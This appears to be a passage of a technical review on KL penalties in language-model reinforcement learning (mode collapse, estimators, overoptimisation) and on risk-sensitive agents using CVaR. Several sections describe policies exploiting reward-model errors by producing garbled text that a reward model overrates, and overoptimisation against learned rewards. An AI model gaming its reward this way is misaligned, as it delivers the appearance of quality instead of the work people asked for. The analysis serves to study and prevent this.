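One reason for the penalty is to keep the text fluent and varied. Without it, the best policy is to produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that matched human preferences exactly. A model that answered every request for a poem with the same excellent poem would maximise its reward, but few people would want to use it. Researchers who trained models on reward alone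 have seen them become less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

The other reason is that reward models make mistakes. They are trained on the judgements of people who often disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model is also least reliable on texts unlike those it was trained on, and fine-tuning can lead the language model to produce strange texts that the reward model scores too highly. The reference model seldom produces such texts, so the penalty discourages them.

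### The reference model as a prior

Under the formula from the first section, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model μ is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. For any two answers,

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = μ(y₁)/μ(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

When a language model is trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β, its odds of giving one response rather than another equal the reference model's odds times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward between the two responses. This factor plays the same role as the strength of the evidence in Bayes' rule. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

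This reading separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, if right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the best policy for a very small β is close to the reference model with its wrong answers removed. An engineer could get the same result without training by sampling from the reference model until a checker accepts an answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the failure to choose a target that captures what people want from the failure to train a model that matches the target.

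They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising reward. But they acknowledge that the Bayesian reading doesn't yet explain some regularities in real training, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

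### A right answer that stays rare

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The best policy is then right with probability

p·e^(1/β) / ( p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

| Right in the reference model | Right at β = 0.2 | Right at β = 0.1 | Right at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
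| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1, a model that finds the right answer once in a million tries should therefore give it only about 2% of the time after perfect training. Similarly, if a positive medical test is 22,000 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but only one person in a million has the disease, about 98% of positive results are false alarms.

Always giving the right answer would earn 1 point and incur a penalty of 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or 1.38, for a total of −0.38. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores about 0. The best policy for this objective scores 0.002 and is wrong 98% of the time.

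Here p is the total probability of all the texts that give the right answer, since they all earn the same reward. Any single solution of several hundred tokens has a far lower probability. Training might not even reach 2%, because the model has to produce a right answer before it can learn from one. With 64 samples each time the question comes up, a right answer would appear only about once in every 16,000 times.

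By the same arithmetic, the penalty protects the model from small errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model writes a certain garbled text one time in a billion, and the reward model overrates it by 1 point compared with everything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces that text about 0.002% of the time. If the reward model overrates it by 2 points, this rises to 33%, and at 3 points the policy produces almost nothing else. The penalty protects the model only from errors smaller than about β·log(1/μ(y)), which is 2.1 points in this example.

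The penalty for departing from the reference model discourages rare outputs, whether they are brilliant answers or text that fools the reward model. It is therefore easier to justify with a learned reward model than with a reliable checker of mathematical answers.

### Two right answers keep their ratio

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential in the odds formula equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the common method 90% of the time and the rare one 10%, with almost no errors. Lowering β reduces the remaining errors but leaves the ratio at nine to one.

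In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one of two reasons why fine-tuned models lack variety. (A *mode* here is a cluster of good answers.) The other is that small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a common setting.

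When the rarer answer also has the higher reward, β decides which one the best policy prefers. The two are equally likely at

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

In one of their simulations, the common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and the rare one earned 1, and their log reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, the policy's preference between the two answers should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

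Juneja and colleagues prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, though nobody would ever see it. This doesn't contradict the result of GX-Chen and colleagues, who require all the high-reward answers to be likely. Korbak and colleagues claim that the penalty maintains the original model's variety. This is true for answers with equal rewards, but the penalty adds no variety that the original model lacked.

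### Training a model to say "1" or "2"

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned 1 point if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They tried a range of β values and random seeds, and with the ordinary penalty, every run but one ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model also preferred.

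Preserved ratios can't fully explain this result. If the original model sometimes said 2, the best policy should keep the same ratio of 2s to 1s. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain. They were suboptimal under the objective, since no value of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the favourite.

Their remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), changes the reward so that the best policy treats all good answers equally. In each batch, it picks as an anchor z the answer that the reference model finds most likely among those scoring above a threshold. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

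r(z) + β·( log μ(z) − log μ(y) )

The added term cancels the effect of the reference probability, so all these answers have the same probability under the best policy. In the example with two methods, the rare one gets an extra 0.22 points (0.1 × log 9), and the best policy uses each method half the time. On the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

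MARA gave smaller gains on realistic tasks. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model, scored it with a second reward model not used in training, and counted how many distinctly different answers it gave. RLOO is a standard method similar to GRPO. The ranges are standard errors.

| Model | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |
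| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 4.0 ± 0.2 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| MARA, ordinary KL penalty | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.1 ± 0.2 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.6 ± 0.3 |

The version with the forward KL penalty (explained in the section on estimates below) beat RLOO on both measures by about two standard errors. With the ordinary penalty, the gain in variety could be due to chance. Every method scored below the original model on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the baseline, but in one task its high-scoring molecules came from fewer distinct structural groups.

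MARA also removes some of the penalty's protection. Above the threshold, it adds reward to texts that are unlikely under the reference model. If the reward model overrates a garbled text enough to put it above the threshold, the best policy gives that text as much probability as any good answer. The method therefore suits rewards that engineers can trust.

### How training can narrow the answers

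Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective of maximising average reward. They study how probabilities change during training rather than where they end up. For answer i, let pᵢ be its probability and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If training follows the exact gradient on a softmax policy, then

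rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

The model reinforces a common answer more often because it samples that answer more often. In the example with two methods, both right answers start with an advantage of 0.9, but the common method gets a push of 0.081 and the rare one only 0.009. Solving the equation without a penalty, and treating all wrong answers as one, gives a ratio of the common method to the rare one that rises from 9 to about 73 when the model is right 90% of the time, and to about 240 at 99%. This could explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on one number.

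Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable under expected return, and that penalties can only oppose it, is too strong for answers with equal rewards. Their argument for exponential growth assumes a constant push, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as the model stops making mistakes, so the ratio grows ever more slowly. With a KL penalty, the training objective is no longer expected return alone, and its best policy has the original nine-to-one ratio. But the pull back to that ratio is weak when β is small, so training may stop long before it has much effect.

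The two papers agree that better exploration wouldn't solve the problem and that designers should change the reward. Sinha and colleagues' method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome among the sampled answers. If 12 of 16 answers reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the first outcome and 4 for the second. The model is then trained to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its original reward.

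The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers. All the methods included a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Each score is the share of valid answers that the trained model's samples covered.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL, which also aims to match a reward distribution | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
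| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the method needs a clear rule for when two answers count as the same, and its frequency estimates are rough. On the causal task, the score was 17.6% with groups of 4 answers, 43.9% with 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

The molecule results are less convincing. On one drug-design task, Sinha and colleagues' baseline found only about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same baseline method on a task with the same name and threshold, and needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100.

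Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward can also lower the task reward. If one answer is worth 1 point and 99 others are worth 0.1 each, the target policy picks the best answer only 9% of the time and averages 0.18 points. MARA avoids this by equalising only the answers above its threshold.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a similar loss of variety in a much simpler setting. They trained a small language model to plan by writing out a path between two nodes in a network of 100. When a correct path earns 1, an incorrect path earns 0, and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, each training step is equivalent to ordinary supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced. The model reached 100% accuracy on the pairs of nodes used in training,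 but the variety of its paths fell during training and kept falling after that point.

Chance probably contributes to that later loss, because each update makes the paths the model happened to sample more likely, and a path it stops sampling gets no further reinforcement. A KL penalty preserved variety, which helped the model with new pairs of nodes when the original model was reasonably capable. However, the penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. The best policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every wrong path the original model could produce, so even that policy loses some training accuracy.

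The loss of variety shows up when a model can try a question several times. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often makes models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one of many attempts right. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and training raises one chance to 100% and lowers the other to 10%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 50% to 55%, but the average chance of at least one success in eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 78%.

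With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy under a KL penalty gives right answers a higher probability than the reference model does on every training question that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This decline must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from how training on these questions affects answers to others.

### Estimating the penalty can change the objective

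The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over all possible answers, so engineers estimate it from the answers that the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. For each token, let w be its probability in the reference model divided by its probability in the current model. The estimates are

K1 = −log w

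K3 = w − 1 − log w

Both estimates are correct on average, because w averages 1 over the model's own choices. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient.

Engineers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. In the reward, it is simply a number that makes a sampled answer more or less attractive. In the loss, software differentiates the estimate directly and ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which answers it samples. The four combinations have different effects:

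| Estimate | Placement | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | The intended penalty plus a push away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

When the k1 estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model is used as a penalty in the loss, its gradient is ∇ log π, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. The penalty therefore adds noise to training but doesn't, on average, pull the model toward its reference model.

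With K3 in the reward, the extra w adds a term to the update that lowers the probability of tokens the reference model favours. This term almost cancels the intended penalty when the two models are close, and can outweigh it when they are further apart. Suppose the reference model chooses evenly between two tokens and the current model picks the first 90% of the time. The intended penalty pushes this probability down with a strength of 0.20β, but the extra term pushes it up with a strength of 0.40β. K3 therefore moves the model further from its reference, which fits the collapses that Shah and colleagues observed.

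GRPO puts K3 in the loss. On average, this gives the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, KL(μ ‖ π), at each token. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ μ), averages over the current model's answers and penalises those that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward version averages over the reference model's answers instead, so the penalty grows when the current model makes those answers unlikely.

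This makes a large difference to rare right answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a forward penalty:

π(y) = β·μ(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, a right answer with a reference probability of one in a million gets about 90%, compared with 2% under the usual penalty. The forward penalty charges almost nothing for making a rare answer common. It mainly charges for reducing the wrong answers to 10% of the total, which costs 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23 points.

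The forward penalty leaves more of the reference model's common mistakes in place. If the reference model is right half the time, the best policy is right 95% of the time under the forward penalty and 99.995% under the usual one. Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so switching to a forward penalty doesn't by itself make rare correct methods more common relative to familiar ones.

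GRPO doesn't match this formula exactly, because it applies the penalty token by token to texts that the current model writes. It also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When one answer in eight is right, the difference in scaled reward between a right and a wrong answer is 3.0, versus 2.0 when half are right. The same β is therefore weaker relative to the reward on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

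Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with each of the two stable versions, and K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training material, in relative terms. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. But the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strict. Smaller values of β worked better for both penalties, so K3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it restricted the model more.

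Putting the penalty in the reward also has a drawback, because the penalties for individual tokens add up over an answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARMOR* that engineers often put the penalty in the loss for reasoning tasks to avoid penalising long answers.

### Overoptimisation with correct rewards

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when training optimises too hard against a learned reward model. The reward model's score keeps rising, but the quality it is supposed to measure eventually falls. They called this *overoptimisation*, and engineers came to treat the KL penalty as a standard defence against it.

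Huang, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a program set the reward by checking the model's answer against the correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising, but accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose and then fell. The reward was correct in both cases, so the model must have learned behaviour that worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

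The researchers then restarted training from the best point before the decline and used that version as the reference model. Without a penalty, accuracy on the competition problems fell immediately. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved for a while and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Performance quickly got worse when they used the original, weaker model as the reference.

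They blame the usual KL penalty for letting a model drop many of the reference model's good answers as long as it keeps some. In their measurements, a larger β reduced the forward KL divergence, which rises when the model drops answers, much less than it reduced the ordinary KL divergence. But their main experiments used K3 in the loss, which already acts as a forward penalty according to Shah and colleagues' analysis. They saw the same decline with another estimate whose gradient matches the usual penalty for each token. The direction of the penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

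The researchers' method, ARMOR, removes the penalty and adds one correct answer from the reference model to every group. These answers expose the model to methods it might otherwise stop using. In their tests, accuracy on the competition problems kept improving past the point where it began to decline under ordinary training.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Recipes for training reasoning models now use a small penalty or none. Standard GRPO includes one, and DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. At that weight, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to certainty adds only 0.014 points to the usual KL penalty, so the penalty does almost nothing to keep the best policy from the right answer. The example in which the model gives the right answer 2% of the time applies to penalty weights a hundred times larger.

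The penalty is also less necessary when a reliable checker supplies the reward, because the reward contains fewer errors for the model to exploit. Reasoning models may have to move far from their starting point, and Huang, Wu and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty discourages useful exploration as well as harmful changes. Removing the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the reference model during training.

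Other engineers keep the penalty but update the reference model, as Ayoub and colleagues did when they trained models to give shorter answers. This lets the trained model move far from its starting point in many small steps. Removing the penalty can let the model exploit flaws in the reward, so *SAGE* (2026) keeps it and adjusts the reference using signals such as the model's uncertainty during its reasoning.

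A small penalty can also stabilise training. To save time, engineers often let one copy of a model generate answers while another learns from them, so the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on number puzzles. Training was unstable without a penalty, but stable with a penalty of β = 0.005 using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

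## Agents trained to avoid rare losses

Suppose an agent can accept a sure loss of 10 points or take a gamble that loses 6 points 95% of the time and 60 points 5% of the time. The gamble has the better average return, −8.7 against −10, so an agent that maximises the task reward takes it. An agent trained on a risk measure may take the sure loss. It then loses 1.3 more points per episode on average than it would by gambling, and 4 more points in 19 episodes out of 20.

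Most of the work below measures risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction q of outcomes. At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. At q = 0.05, the worst outcomes of the gamble are all −60, so its CVaR is −60. At q = 0.10, half are −60 and half are −6, so the CVaR is −33. For any q of at least 0.05, the gamble's CVaR is −6 − 2.7/q, which is better than −10 only if q is above 0.675.

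*Exponential utility* is an older approach. It scores a random return R by

−(1/θ) · log( average of exp(−θR) )

where a larger θ makes the agent more averse to risk, and the score approaches the average return as θ goes to zero. The agent switches to the sure loss when θ is above about 0.015.

| Objective | Sure loss | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −10 | −8.7 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.01 | −10 | −9.5 |
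| Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 | −10 | −16.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.10 | −10 | −33 |
| CVaR at level 0.05 | −10 | −60 |

Both measures are equivalent to taking the average after an opponent has changed the odds. For CVaR, the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/q, as *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) sets out. At q = 0.10, it raises the chance of losing 60 points from 5% to 50%. For exponential utility, the opponent can choose any odds but incurs a penalty of 1/θ times their KL divergence from the true ones. Its best choice follows the first section's formula for a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. At θ = 0.05, it raises the chance of the 60-point loss to 44%.

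Under exponential utility, an agent's choices depend on the units of the reward. If a designer divides every loss by ten, the agent with θ = 0.05 takes the gamble, while the CVaR agents choose as before. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, lists this independence of scale as one of four conditions for a rational measure of risk. Another is that an option with a better result in every case should never count as riskier. The average minus the variance, also a common objective, can violate this condition. A free ticket that wins 10 points half the time has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, and an agent with this objective refuses it although the ticket can't lose points.

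Improving some outcomes without worsening others never lowers CVaR, but it may not raise it. For example, a sure −10 and an option that gives −10 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest both have a CVaR of −10 at level 0.05. An agent trained only on CVaR therefore has no reason to prefer the second option, even though its average is 9.5 points higher. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR in a Markov decision process, and proposes choosing the one with the highest average return. Without that second step, a cautious agent may give up some reward without becoming any safer.

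### The long way round a guard

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze with a similar choice. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per move, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is on duty in 20% of episodes. The guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, and the agent can't know in advance whether it will lose them. The long route avoids the zone.

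An agent that crosses the zone loses 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, which is less than it would lose from the extra moves on the long route. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short route are roughly the worst quarter of those with a guard. Losses to the guard follow an exponential distribution, so in these episodes they average 32 × (1 + log 4), or about 76 points.

Greenberg and colleagues compared three training methods. Policy gradient (PG) maximises the average return by making actions more likely when they lead to high returns. The other two methods optimise CVaR at level 0.05. GCVaR, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the standard policy-gradient method for CVaR, and CeSoR is Greenberg and colleagues' own method.

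| Method | Behaviour in the maze | Average return | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | Takes the short route | 4 | −63 |
| CeSoR | Takes the long route | 2 | −7 |
| GCVaR | Avoids the guard but doesn't reach the target | −32 | −32 |

CeSoR scores 2 points less per episode than PG on average, but 56 points more in the worst 5% of episodes. Its route resembles Sarsa's detour round the cliff, but it isn't a response to exploration noise and remains the best route for CeSoR's objective when exploration stops. Each agent does better than the other on its own objective, so their routes could differ without either having learned badly.

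### Spare servers and a safer distance

In the second task, the agent runs a computing service for an hour per episode. Users send about three requests per second, each of which takes a server about a second. Roughly once in 72 episodes, a sudden event doubles the rate of requests, which then falls back over several minutes. The agent can add or remove one server each minute, and a new server takes two minutes to start. Running servers and keeping users waiting both reduce the agent's reward.

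These are the methods' costs, with PG's set to 100 and GCVaR's worked out from the percentages that Greenberg and colleagues report:

| Method | Usual number of servers | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| CeSoR | 5 | 107 | 56 |
| GCVaR | 8 | 160 | 67 |

Keeping up with ordinary demand takes at least four servers. A fifth looks idle most of the time, but it cuts the cost of the worst hours by 44%. It raises the usual server bill by 25% but the total average cost by only 7%, presumably because users also wait less in ordinary hours.

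The CVaR objective only partly explains why GCVaR's policy runs eight servers at all times. This policy protects against the worst hours better than PG's, but running five servers, and adding more when demand rises, costs less both on average and in the worst 1%. The objective therefore explains the fifth server, and the other three are a result of poor learning.

In the third task, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and should stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader picks a random action, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes include one. The car behind sees the leader's position with a delay of 0.7 seconds. PG learned to drive close behind and had occasional accidents. CeSoR kept a larger distance and used the accelerator and brake less often. It avoided those accidents, and its cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower.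 GCVaR stayed even further back and did worse than PG on CVaR, the measure it was trained to optimise.

### Blindness to success

GCVaR failed in the maze because of how it selects the episodes it learns from. At each training step the agent plays N episodes, here 400. GCVaR finds the return v that separates the worst fraction q from the rest, and then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

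(1/(qN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − v) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the first sum covers only the worst episodes, here 20 of the 400, and Rᵢ is the return of episode i. The factor Rᵢ − v is never positive. The method therefore learns only by making the actions in bad episodes less likely, and never directly makes a good action more likely.

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. In the worst episodes, the guard took a large payment, so GCVaR learned to stay out of the zone. By about the tenth step, the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target in the worst 20 episodes of most batches. These episodes all had a return of exactly −32, so Rᵢ − v was zero for each, and the update was zero.

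Meanwhile, the agent was still finding the long route by chance. Around the fifteenth step, up to half of the episodes in a batch used it. None of them ranked among the worst 5%, so GCVaR never learned from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*.

They also prove that chance is unlikely to free the agent. Suppose a fraction b of episodes share the same lowest return, and b is larger than q. The probability that the method sees anything better within n training steps is at most

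n · exp( −2N(b − q)² )

With q = 0.05, b = 0.25 and 400 episodes per step, the chance of escape is about one in 80 million over a million steps. In the maze, b reached 0.9. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5% of a larger sample is more likely to contain only the shared return.

GCVaR's final policy does not trade average return for safety, since CeSoR's long route is better on both average return and CVaR. Someone who compared GCVaR only with PG could mistake its policy for caution, because its CVaR of −32 is much better than PG's −63.

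Greenberg and colleagues found the cause by recording which episodes reached the update and by testing the two parts of CeSoR separately. The first part, soft risk, starts with q = 1, so the method learns from the whole batch, and lowers q steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. The second, a sampler, makes difficult conditions more common during training. In the maze, it makes guards more frequent and their payments larger, and the update corrects for this by giving these episodes less weight.

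With only the sampler, the agent was as blind as GCVaR. With only soft risk, it learned from episodes on the long route but settled on the short one, which is better on average. By the time q was low enough to favour the long route, the agent no longer tried it. The agent learned the long route only when it used both. If the correction for the extra guards were exact, the sampler wouldn't change the average update. Its benefit must therefore come from making the update less noisy or from limits the researchers put on the correction.

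GCVaR isn't the only method with this blindness. The researchers also tried a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. When they trained it to choose actions by CVaR, it scored −32 on both measures, the same as GCVaR. CeSoR's success is less certain to carry over to other tasks, because it requires control over the training conditions, as in a simulator. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

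### When caution looks like slow learning

In the maze, failed learning looked like caution, but the reverse can also happen. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) analysed the choices of 792 people in a psychology experiment with 200 rounds. In each round, people chose between two options, which led with different probabilities to one of two further pairs of options. They then chose from that pair and received either a reward or nothing. The chances of a reward drifted over time.

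The researchers fitted two models to each person's choices. One valued an option by its estimated average reward. The other used the CVaR of that estimate, which lowered the value of options the person hadn't tried recently and knew less about. The CVaR model fitted slightly better overall and clearly better for many people, but the simpler model fitted better for about 60% of participants.

For the people who seemed averse to risk, the simpler model instead estimated slower learning from new results and a stronger habit of repeating earlier choices. A simulation shows why. Each agent chose option A for several rounds, and then A stopped paying. The agent that compared averages switched to the less familiar option B in round 10. Agents that used CVaR at levels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 learned at the same rate but switched in rounds 11, 12 and 13, respectively, because they were more uncertain about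 B.

The human data can't show which explanation is right for each person. Some tendency to repeat choices remained even in the CVaR model, and when Gagne and Dayan tested their method on simulated choices, it recovered the true levels of risk aversion only moderately well. But the simulation shows that an observer who leaves risk out of the model can mistake risk aversion for slow learning.

### The same choice after good and bad luck

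CVaR can make an agent choose differently in what looks like the same situation. For example, an agent might face a 5% chance of losing 100 points, whatever it does, before it chooses between a sure −10 and the gamble. Its objective is CVaR at level 0.10, measured over the whole episode.

| Policy | Average return | CVaR at level 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | −13.70 | −83.00 |
| Always take the sure loss | −15.00 | −60.00 |
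| Gamble only after the early loss | −14.94 | −59.35 |
| Gamble only without the early loss | −13.77 | −83.65 |

The policy with the best CVaR gambles after the early loss and otherwise takes the sure loss. After the early loss, the episode is among the worst 10% whatever happens next, so every possible result counts towards CVaR and the agent maximises the average. Without the early loss, the episode is among the worst 10% mainly if the agent gambles and loses 60 points, so the agent avoids the gamble.

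An observer who saw only the second choice would see the agent sometimes avoid a gamble and sometimes take it, as if it had no settled preference. This apparent inconsistency disappears if the state includes the reward so far. Exponential utility doesn't produce this behaviour in undiscounted tasks. Since exp(−θ(x + y)) = exp(−θx)·exp(−θy), the past loss x scales every option's score by the same factor and doesn't affect which is best.

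### Plans that the agent abandons

The policy in the table follows a plan fixed at the start. Many agents instead reapply the same CVaR level in every state, and Gagne and Dayan show that such an agent can abandon its own plan. In their example, going right from state A gives 2 points 90% of the time and leads to state B the other 10%. In B, going right gives 0, while going left gives 1 point 90% of the time and −2 the other 10%.

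| Plan for state B | Average return from A | CVaR at level 0.1 from A | CVaR at level 0.1 once in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Go left | 1.87 | 0.7 | −2 |

When the agent is at A, the worst tenth of outcomes is everything that can happen in B, so it plans to go left there, which gives the better average. Once it reaches B, it considers only the worst tenth of what can still happen, which is the −2, and goes right. Researchers call this *time inconsistency*. The agent has learned nothing that would justify the change, and its original plan was better both on average and by CVaR measured from A.

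One solution is to use a *static* risk measure, which applies once to the total return of the episode. The agent commits to the judgement it made at the start, so it has to adjust its level as events unfold. In the example, it uses a level of 0.1 in A and 1 in B.

The other solution is a *dynamic* risk measure. The agent works backwards from the end and gives each state a single value, the CVaR of the next reward plus the next state's value. In the example, B is worth 0 because the agent will go right in B, and it already accounts for this in A. Its plans are consistent, and its best action depends only on the current state. But it gives up the plan with a CVaR of 0.7 from A.

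Dynamic measures can also make an agent far more cautious than their level suggests, because the caution builds up with each step. In Rigter's example, each of two random steps goes well or badly with equal probability. The worst two of the four equally likely endings have costs of 4 and 2. At level 0.5, the static CVaR of the cost is their average, 3. The dynamic CVaR counts only the bad outcome at each step, which gives 4, although both steps go badly only 25% of the time. At level 0.1, three bad steps in a row can determine the value even if they happen once in 1,000 episodes. In an extended version of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent with a dynamic measure accepts a sure loss of 4 points to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

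In the example with the early loss, an agent that applied CVaR dynamically at level 0.10 would always take the sure loss. This policy is slightly worse than the best static policy, both on average and by CVaR over the whole episode. It is still optimal for the agent's own objective, so an observer needs to know whether the designers chose static or dynamic CVaR, as well as the level.

### A shortcut that picks the wrong action

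The static measure is harder to optimise because the right risk level in each state depends on how the agent got there. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method, which many others adopted, that stores the current risk level as part of the state and computes the value of each state at each level. Hau and colleagues show that this method can choose an action that is bad even when judged by CVaR.

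The method starts from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy at level q. An opponent chooses a weight wₛ for each possible next state s, and the weights must sum to 1. If pₛ is the true probability of that state, the agent uses the level q·wₛ/pₛ there, which can't exceed 1. The policy's CVaR is the lowest weighted sum of these CVaRs that the opponent can reach. Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose the best action for each state and level separately. The agent therefore chooses after seeing the opponent's weights, while a real policy has to be fixed before the opponent responds.

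In Hau and colleagues' first example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and q is 0.5. State 2 always gives 10 points. In state 1, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 100 points with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If the opponent puts weight w on state 1, the two policies score

- sure 0: 10 − 10w
- gamble: the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50

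If the agent commits to the sure 0, the opponent chooses w = 1 and the score is 0. If the agent commits to the gamble, the opponent chooses w = 0.4 and the score is −14. The best CVaR is therefore 0. If the agent can choose after the opponent sets the weights, the opponent's best choice is w = 0.6 and the score is 4. The method returns this score of 4, although no policy achieves it.

In a second example, with three actions, the false value leads the method to choose badly. At level 0.5, it predicts a CVaR of 100 for its policy, but the policy's actual CVaR is 0, and another action would give 50. Hau and colleagues can make this gap as large as they like by changing the rewards. They name several later papers that relied on the method, including one that forms a chapter of Rigter's thesis.

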